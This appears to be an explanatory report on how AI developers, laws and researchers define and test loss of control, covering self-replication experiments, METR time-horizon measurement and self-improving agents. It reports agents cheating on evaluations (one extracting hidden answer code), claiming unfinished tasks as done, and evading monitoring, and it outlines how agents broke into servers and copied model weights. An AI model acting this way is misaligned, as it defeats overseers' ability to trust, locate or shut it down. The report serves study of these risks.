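The same revision added a threshold for AI research, on the grounds that rapid progress could outpace the company's ability to evaluate new risks. In March 2025, Anthropic split this into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. If a model had crossed the lower level, the company would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of models pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed this level, so it began to write reports on the risk of sabotage even for models it thought were below it. Two weeks after publishing the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic made sabotage a separate threshold.

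OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It split up its Model Autonomy category, keeping self-improvement among its main categories and moving long unsupervised work and replication to a list for further research. It moved those two because it did not yet understand well enough how they would lead to severe harm. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported the new list, which also includes hiding abilities and evading safeguards. OpenAI's definition of replication excludes any harm that relies on abilities in the main categories, so an agent that spread by breaking into well-protected computers would presumably come under cybersecurity.

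Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, included a level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. The current one has no such level, and Google doesn't explain why in its list of changes. Google mentions the possibility of a model stealing its own weights only as one of the risks its security measures address.

There is a good argument for the change. A copy on a rented server isn't a catastrophe until it does something harmful, whereas a system that helps train its successors might do lasting damage without leaving its developer's computers. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2025, when it said that its worries about advanced AI research generally involved sabotage from inside the company and did not depend on anyone stealing a model.

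A more suspicious reading is that the companies replaced a test that models might soon pass with thresholds that are harder for outsiders to check. Testers can check in a sandbox whether an agent copies itself, but they need the company's cooperation to measure how much its research has sped up or how much its staff rely on AI. This doesn't show that the companies acted in bad faith, since they may have had sound reasons for the change, but outsiders now have to take more on trust.

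### Loss of control in law

Governments have mostly built on the companies' work. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and it combines the two documents' approaches to loss of control.

The EU code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible sources, including self-replication, self-improvement, deception and power-seeking. It doesn't set a level of ability at which any of these becomes unacceptable, but requires developers to define their own measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

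SB 53 focuses more on conduct and harm. It covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, the model could evade the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher bar, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

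The Californian law also requires developers to tell the state if a model deceives them to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This doesn't apply if the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. Large developers must also publish their safety frameworks and follow them, so a threshold that a company set for itself can become legally binding, even if it is a poor one.

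### Scales instead of triggers

A capability threshold is meant to determine whether a company has to act. Some researchers have instead tried to grade systems or outcomes, without assuming that the danger begins at a single point.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or, at the highest level, only an observer. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a weak agent that tidies folders overnight with nobody able to intervene could be at the top of their scale, while a highly capable model that only answers questions would be near the bottom. The scale helps in deciding how much supervision an agent should have, but it is little help in judging how dangerous the agent would be without supervision.

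OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* grades capability, in three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** the model reliably completes complex tasks, though not at an expert's level, and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations.
- **Tier 2:** it is about as useful as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
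- **Tier 3:** it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. For example, it could acquire resources despite active efforts to stop it.

Each tier combines skill at work with skill at hiding, and a model may be far better at one than the other. A model that surpassed the best experts but was easy to monitor would meet half of Tier 3's description and fail half of Tier 2's. OpenAI doesn't explain which tier it would belong to. The company says that, apart from self-improvement, these tiers are exploratory and may change substantially.

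In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, distinguishes three outcomes by how severe the harm is and how long it lasts: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. These categories help to separate an agent that exceeds its permissions for an afternoon from one that nobody can ever stop, but they don't show in advance which models could cause either. Apollo therefore also recommends limiting where developers deploy agents, what tools they give them and what they permit them to do. None of these limits requires agreement about a dangerous level of capability.

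The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, sets two kinds of threshold. Red lines mark intolerable risks, and yellow lines give early warning of them. A model below the yellow line can be released routinely with continued monitoring. Between the lines, it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and beyond the red line its developer should suspend development or deployment. When the laboratory applied the framework to existing models, it tested self-replication as a separate risk, alongside autonomous AI research and strategic deception. Self-replication therefore still has its own line in China, although the three American companies have demoted it.

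### What an outsider could check

An independent tester with full access to a model could at least partly check several of these thresholds. Google's stealth threshold describes abilities that testers can look for in a sandbox, although they would still have to judge how much evasion amounts to significantly undermining human control. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold is easier to check, since a software flaw either can be exploited or can't. Yellow lines are also fairly easy to check when they correspond to scores on published tests.

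The AI research thresholds are much harder for outsiders to check. To check whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, an outsider would need a measure of progress, an estimate of the pace without AI, and enough knowledge of the company's work to separate the effect of automation from that of extra staff or computers. Published test scores could help measure the pace, but the other information is inside the company. Checking whether a model could replace every researcher would be just as hard without access to the researchers' work. Anthropic's sabotage threshold also depends on what access its AI systems have inside the company.

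*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI alone decides whether it has reached its self-improvement threshold, even though it has a commercial interest in continuing. According to the critique, the report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. The critique also says OpenAI hasn't defined "superhuman research-scientist". Existing systems already surpass people at some kinds of research, so without a definition, no one could tell when the threshold had been crossed.

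Anthropic has partly addressed this kind of objection. It must obtain an outside review if a risk report covers a model past the automated R&D threshold and the public version leaves out important information. It also shares the full report with at least 200 employees. The outside reviewers can publish their disagreements, but the company still makes the decision. The review requirement also applies only after Anthropic has concluded that the threshold was crossed.

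### A common yardstick

Since each company measures its own progress differently, a shared limit would need a shared measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens, its log-perplexity is

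L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the text before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity itself is e^L, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measured this on its own internal source code (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. By the formula above, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2.

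These differences look small for such a large change in what models can do, so a limit would have to be set precisely. Pachocki also says he doesn't know what the new abilities will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Developers would then draw the line where monitoring can no longer keep up, without first having to identify a particular dangerous ability.

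On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea of limiting how intelligent AI may become. They want laboratories to agree on the limits, with safeguards required before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

Comparing different companies' models would be difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to 900 for both. If one divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.72, and the second model looks much closer to the limit. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, but companies would still need a shared text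 that none of their models had trained on, and outsiders can't use OpenAI's private code for this.

Mowshowitz (2026) still welcomes the proposal in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calling perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a commentator from METR who doubts that it is exactly right but prefers it to computing power as a measure, because much recent progress has come from using computers more efficiently.

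Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than that, so training compute seems to be a poor guide too, though it is one of the easier things for an outsider to estimate.

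Kaplan's other objection, which matters most for autonomous agents, was that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Rewarding a model for completing tasks can make it much better at long, unsupervised work without making it better at predicting text. overfeed.news notes, and OpenAI acknowledges, that reasoning step by step doesn't lower a model's perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its agents became more capable of acting on their own.

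## Tests of self-replication and resource acquisition

The main American developers no longer use self-replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but researchers still test for it because people can't switch off an agent if they don't know where it is running. Models have become much better at these tests since 2023. The results are difficult to compare, though, because "self-replication" can mean anything from copying a file into a folder to running a profitable business while avoiding detection.

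### A definition from 2023

In 2023, a researcher at ARC Evals (later METR) tried to describe a level of ability, called autonomous replication and adaptation, at which a system acting by itself would be seriously worrying. In the scenario used to define it, an agent starts in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, a copy of its own weights and scaffold, and a little money. The agent meets the threshold if it can pay for and set up copies of itself, each with roughly the resources it started with, and become plausibly hard to shut down. To do so, it must earn more than it spends on its upkeep, obtain more computing power, install itself on new machines and adapt when things change. The definition doesn't cover stealing the weights in the first place.

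It would be unsafe to release an agent to test whether it can make a fortune and evade the police, so the researcher made four simplifying assumptions. First, an agent only has to go from one copy to a few, and testers assume that it could then make many. Second, it only has to be plausibly able to survive attempts to shut it down, for example because it is hard to detect. Third, it has to cope with changes that might happen within a year, such as a bank tightening its checks, but not with worldwide changes made to keep bots out. Fourth, where a realistic test would be dangerous or impractical, testers assume that circumstances favour the agent.

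Even with these assumptions, a full test would be expensive and need a lot of judgement. The researcher sketched a cheaper substitute that separates necessary tasks from borderline ones. Almost any system at the threshold should manage the necessary tasks, such as finding information online, opening accounts, installing a small model and fixing simple software faults. Borderline tasks include earning money through freelance work or fraud, running a model too large for one chip, training another model and managing human contractors. Many systems at the threshold could do these, but a system might replicate without being able to do all of them. The researcher suggested that a developer could keep its models below a fixed success rate, such as 50%, on tasks of about borderline difficulty.

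Failing the necessary tasks is good evidence that a system is below the threshold. The 50% cut-off is less reliable. It was an example in a rough proposal, not a measurement of where replication begins. An agent needs only one dependable source of income, so it could fail most of the money-making tasks and still pay for its copies. The researcher also thought that success on even a few borderline tasks might call for a closer look.

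The researcher also listed tasks that would suggest a system had passed the threshold, such as founding a start-up and raising at least $1 million from reputable investors, but considered them impractical to test.

### RepliBench

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has built a much larger set of tests along similar lines. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, adapted fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to work backwards from an accident to the failures that would cause it. They worked backwards from an agent replicating across the internet to four abilities it would need:

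- obtaining resources, such as money and computing power
- obtaining a model's weights from the place where they are stored
- getting a copy to run on new computers
- keeping the copy running there for a long time, out of human control

They then divided these abilities into 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks in total. Testers run the tasks in a sandbox and, where possible, simulate outside services such as payment processors.

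The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when Black and colleagues counted only the hardest variants. These scores are less impressive than they sound. They measure pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10.

This reaches 50% when p is just under 7%, so a model can score above 50% while failing more than nine attempts in ten. The measure makes sense if an agent can keep trying until something works, but it is misleading if the first failure would alert someone or if many steps must succeed in a row.

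The models did well on tasks with a clear interface, such as renting computers from a cloud provider or handling cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they all failed a simple version of the "know your customer" identity check that financial services use. They also struggled to get model weights past realistic security and to set up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replication, but might soon if they improved in these areas or had human help.

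Some failures may not have been due to a lack of ability. AISI's *RepliBench* page describes agents that claimed to have finished a task without taking any action. Others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious. Low scores are therefore weaker evidence of inability, because a capable model that objects to a task on ethical grounds can look incapable until someone trains it to comply.

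AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives newer results. It reports that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. These models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting up copies and keeping them running. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several actions in a row without anyone noticing. The results cover models released up to October 2025, which are well behind today's best.

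### Whole copies in easy conditions

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai asked agents to do a simpler job from start to finish, rather than testing many separate skills. In their first study, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they told agents running on two open-weight models to replicate themselves. Meta's Llama model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen model in nine.

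In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems and found that 11 could replicate themselves. To succeed, an agent had to create a running copy of itself on a machine it could access, and the copy had to have the same functions as the original and be able to keep running without it. The researchers did not tell the agents how to do this. They mostly chose open-weight models, because a copied agent that relied on a model on OpenAI's servers would stop working if OpenAI switched that model off.

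Pan and colleagues also found that replication occurred only in models with an average score above 39 on LiveBench, a public benchmark of general ability. Success increased with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. But they ran only ten trials per system, so these results are compatible with true rates of about 2% to 40% for the smaller model and about 40% to 89% for the larger. The score of 39 is also specific to this task and this scaffold, which prompted models to plan three steps ahead. A harder task would presumably have required a higher score.

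OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own models, which ranked higher on public leaderboards, could complete only a few of the key sub-tasks of replication. Pan and colleagues say the companies published too little about their scaffolds for others to reproduce the results, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The Fudan task also required much less than the 2023 definition, because the agents didn't have to earn money or stay hidden, and they already had access to the weights they needed to copy.

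*SOCK*, a benchmark by Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), gave eight models five tasks, which ranged from copying some code into the current folder to placing it in a neighbouring container, an isolated environment on the same network. The models completed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task, or 65%. No model got past level 2 on the benchmark's scales for replication and persistence, which both run from 0 to 5, but none of the tasks goes past level 2, so the models may be capable of more. The researchers left out acquiring money or computing power because it was too complex to simulate.

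SOCK's overall score combines task success with speed, resource use and how inconspicuous the model stays. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed two tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed all five, and both scored 52.76. Gemini 2.5 Pro also completed all five but scored 7.58, because it was slow and used too many resources on two of them. For assessing replication risk, its success probably matters more than its inefficiency.

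### Breaking in and copying

In May 2026, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, published a test that included breaking into another computer. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a single prompt. The agent had to exploit a flaw to gain control of a server, then install a working model there and the scaffold to run it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

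| Model | Released | Runs in which it refused | Success, excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 of 40 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 42 of 127 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46 of 82 | 33% | 15% |

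Excluding refusals makes sense in a capability test, but it more than doubles the figure for GPT-5.4. Refusals are also an unreliable safeguard. Air and colleagues found that they were inconsistent and depended on how the prompt framed the task. Anyone can also remove them from an open-weight model with further training.

The newer models produced more working copies than Opus 4 because they were better at ordinary technical work, namely moving very large files and getting a complicated program to run. They were no better at breaking in, since Opus 4 had already gained control of the server in all 36 runs. But Opus 4 transferred the weights in only eight of those runs and produced a working copy in two. Opus 4.5 gained control in all 37 runs in which it didn't refuse and transferred the weights in 32, but it produced only six copies that answered requests. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of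 36 runs and produced 29 working copies. Paying customers want agents that can do this kind of technical work, so a developer could hardly avoid improving it.

The researchers told the models to replicate, so the results don't show whether a model would do so unprompted. Each target had one simple flaw, held login details that real websites rarely expose, and lacked the defences a company would normally have. The researchers also gave the agent the target's address and made sure the target had suitable chips. But they didn't train any model for the task or tune its scaffold, so these models may be able to do more than the results show.

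Palisade had the Claude and GPT models copy an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, rather than themselves, because their own weights are on their developers' servers. The 81% is therefore how often Opus 4.6 could install a model on a poorly protected machine. To replicate itself, it would also have to get its own weights past Anthropic's security, which the study didn't test.

Open-weight models don't face that obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B copied itself in 19% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. The much smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33%, the same rate at which GPT-5.4 copied another model's weights.

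Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one experiment, they saved each successful copy of the larger Qwen model and used it to attack a new target. The success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third. At these rates, a chain with only one attempt at each stage would produce all three copies about 0.1% of the time. In another experiment, however, the smaller Qwen model spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first prompt.

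An agent outside a test could try to copy itself more than once. Its numbers would grow if each copy, on average, made more than one new copy before defenders removed it. That depends on how many suitable targets a copy could find and how quickly defenders would respond, and Palisade's experiments measured neither.

### The parts and the whole

Palisade's results for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B show that success on separate skills overstates success at self-replication. Of the 47 runs in which the model didn't refuse, 64% gained control of the target, 26% went on to locate the model files and 19% produced a working copy. Measuring only the break-in would have given a success rate more than three times the rate for replication.

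Palisade tracked nine steps. If p1 is the success rate at the first step, p2 the success rate among runs that reached the second, and so on, the chance of completing the job is

P = p1 × p2 × … × p9.

The average of the nine rates was about 85%, which sounds like the record of a fairly competent agent. Their product was 19%.

With open-weight models, one agent was meant to break into the target and then launch a second to do the copying, so that neither would run out of working memory. The biggest loss came at this handoff, where half the runs that gained control of the target never launched the second agent. A test of separate skills would probably miss this problem. Air and colleagues usually blamed later failures on a full memory or a time limit, not a lack of ability. Better scaffolding might therefore fix many of these failures without changing the model.

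The same arithmetic explains how success rates for the whole task can jump suddenly. Nine steps at 85% each give a success rate of 23%, while nine steps at 95% give 63%. A modest improvement in each skill can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. All the models Palisade tested were good at breaking in, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy in 132 attempts. GPT-5.4 then succeeded a third of the time. Counting only complete copies would have given little warning of this. Tests of separate skills don't reliably show whether an agent can replicate today, but they may be better at showing that it will soon be able to.

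Tests of separate skills can also make an agent look less dangerous than it is, because it may not need every skill. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent found that the model it had to copy was publicly available and downloaded it. An agent that takes over other people's computers doesn't need to rent any, so it may never face an identity check. Failing at one skill rules out replication only if every possible route requires that skill, so AISI says that models that can't do all the RepliBench tasks probably can't replicate, but only "under the model we are considering".

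### Money, machines and size

None of the tests of complete copying required an agent to support itself, although the 2023 definition required this and an agent that rents its computers would have to do it. The results on getting and spending money come from simulations like those in RepliBench. These can show that an agent knows how to make a payment or ask for a donation, but not that it could earn a steady income from people who might become suspicious.

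An agent that breaks into computers could do without an income, but it would need to find enough suitable machines. Air and colleagues think this would probably be the main bottleneck, because few servers on the open internet have the necessary chips, and the agent would also have to be able to reach them and break in. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes. Cybersecurity experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably attract attention (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). One of them, Watkins, said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos couldn't feasibly replicate at present because it needs so many resources.

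Palisade replies that large transfers are routine in places that run AI models. Air and colleagues add that making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. But that median comes from ordinary attacks, and a large AI model may be easier to notice. Watkins is probably right about the largest models, but the objection weakens as smaller models become more capable. Several researchers have studied these smaller models in 2026.

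A team that included researchers at the universities of Toronto and Cambridge built a computer worm, a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine, around a small open-weight model (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 467*). The worm runs its model on the computers it takes over, so no AI provider can cut it off. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) notes that earlier work had dismissed models of this size as too weak to pose a serious threat of replication, and concludes that a model running on a single chip now makes good enough decisions. Because the researchers designed the worm to spread, it is evidence about misuse and capability, not about an agent escaping of its own accord.

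In October, two researchers at Anthropic considered much cheaper hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines whether small models could install themselves on household devices. The researchers divided a model with 26 billion parameters among 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). The model ran, but very slowly. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives its speed as 0.39 tokens a second, at which a 1,000-token step would take about 43 minutes.

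In a separate test, Zhou and Freeman gave agents a simulated network of eight devices and told them to spread. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, as one would expect from Palisade's results. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

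The small models also got better at the setup task without any change to their weights. When they left notes for later copies, their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, according to Nolan. A test of a single copy would miss this kind of adaptation.

Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic had engineered the experiment to succeed. The researchers' own software launched the agents, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. Zhou and Freeman accept part of this. Saxton quotes them as warning that the open access makes the results an upper bound, and as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The test is decent evidence that a model can set itself up on unfamiliar machines, but it did not measure whether the same model could break into them.

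Zhou and Freeman expect that a replicator of this kind would take days to double but would be hard to eradicate, because it could not be switched off from one central place. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become about 1,000 in a month. Each group of devices would still run a small model very slowly, and such a model would probably be poor at the planning and research that loss-of-control scenarios usually involve. The models most capable of serious harm still need data centres, where people can more easily find them and turn them off.

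## Tests of long unsupervised work and self-improvement

In the replication tests, agents often failed a job even though they could do each step, because they had to get many steps right in a row. Almost any ambitious goal would pose the same difficulty, so evaluators measure the length of the tasks that models can complete. They also test whether AI systems can improve themselves, because a system that can do so might become more capable than it was when tested.

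### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it is a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
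2. An agent attempts each task several times. Each attempt passes or fails, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking.
3. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. It reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is a logistic function, which falls smoothly from 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. If t is the length of a task, the chance of success is

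p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is 1/2 when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. Both come from one curve with a β of about 0.6. For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, and raising it to the power 1/β and multiplying by 12 hours gives a little over one hour. The same curve predicts that the model would complete 66% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. An employer who needs reliable work might therefore consider Opus 4.6 suited to one-hour tasks, but the 40% figure is more relevant to concerns about occasional success at ambitious ones.

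These figures reflect a correction METR made in March 2026. METR removed a penalty from its software that had made every curve slightly too shallow, and the change lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is for a person, not how long people can leave an agent alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. An agent might run unattended for a month, solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems, but METR would count that as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

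A model succeeds at about half of the tasks as long as its time horizon, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent's chance of achieving a particular goal would therefore depend heavily on which kind of task the goal required.

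### A trend that outran the tasks

The first version of GPT-4, released in 2023, had a 50% horizon of about three and a half minutes. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. It estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

The estimates for individual models are much less certain. When METR changed the tasks, the estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the others. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the model was close to passing every task in the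 test.

METR also tried several reasonable changes to its analysis and found that most of them lowered the 50% horizons of recent models:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Use only private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only private tasks and adjust for errors | 5 h 20 min |

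Giving the model a better record on short tasks lowers its 50% horizon because one formula has to fit the whole range of task lengths. A few unexpected failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubles to more than two hours. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis choices.

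Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded the range the test could measure. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The website tokenfeed counted only five tasks that long among the test's 228. METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

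In June, METR ran into a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how well METR detected such attempts and how it scored them, so a single estimate would have reflected the scoring method as much as the model's ability.

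METR's newest measurements date from November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an updated assessment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The longer tasks allow METR to measure longer horizons, but it still has to estimate how long a person would take on many of them.

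Outsiders have checked METR's statistics and found the trend more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's method also ignores people who failed a task, and counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger experts had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the doubling time might change too.

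*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor always makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. So a threshold set in hours would be a poor guide to how much more capable a model must become to reach it, and METR's uncertainty about the hours makes such a threshold even harder to apply.

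### Shorter horizons on real work

METR's tasks are more self-contained than most jobs, with clearer instructions and results that a computer can score. The people METR times are also new to the task, like a freelancer starting a contract, so an experienced employee would often be faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically.

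Data from inside OpenAI support the same conclusion. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on this kind of internal work with those implied by benchmarks. For the best models on 1 September, benchmark scores implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which would put the internal horizons at about 12 and nine minutes. When he compares benchmark and internal results for the same models, the ratios are still 33 and 41.

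Part of the gap may come from the 80% standard. If more than a fifth of the short jobs that staff give an agent are impossible, no model could reach 80%. Naam discusses impossible tasks as an objection to his comparison. His benchmark horizons are also extrapolations from a general index of ability, not measurements by METR, and Anthropic has not published data detailed enough to include. Still, he seems right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for employees.

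### Agents that change their own code

"Self-improvement" can mean that an agent rewrites the software around its model, or that AI systems do the research that produces a better model. Researchers have already built agents that do the first.

The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber from 2003. It could rewrite any of its own software, including the part that searches for improvements, once it had proved that the change would be beneficial. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with a single coding agent that runs on an existing model. It then repeats a cycle:

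- It picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
- That agent receives a suggestion for a new feature and adds it to its own code.
- The system scores the new version on a set of programming problems and can use it as the parent of later ones.

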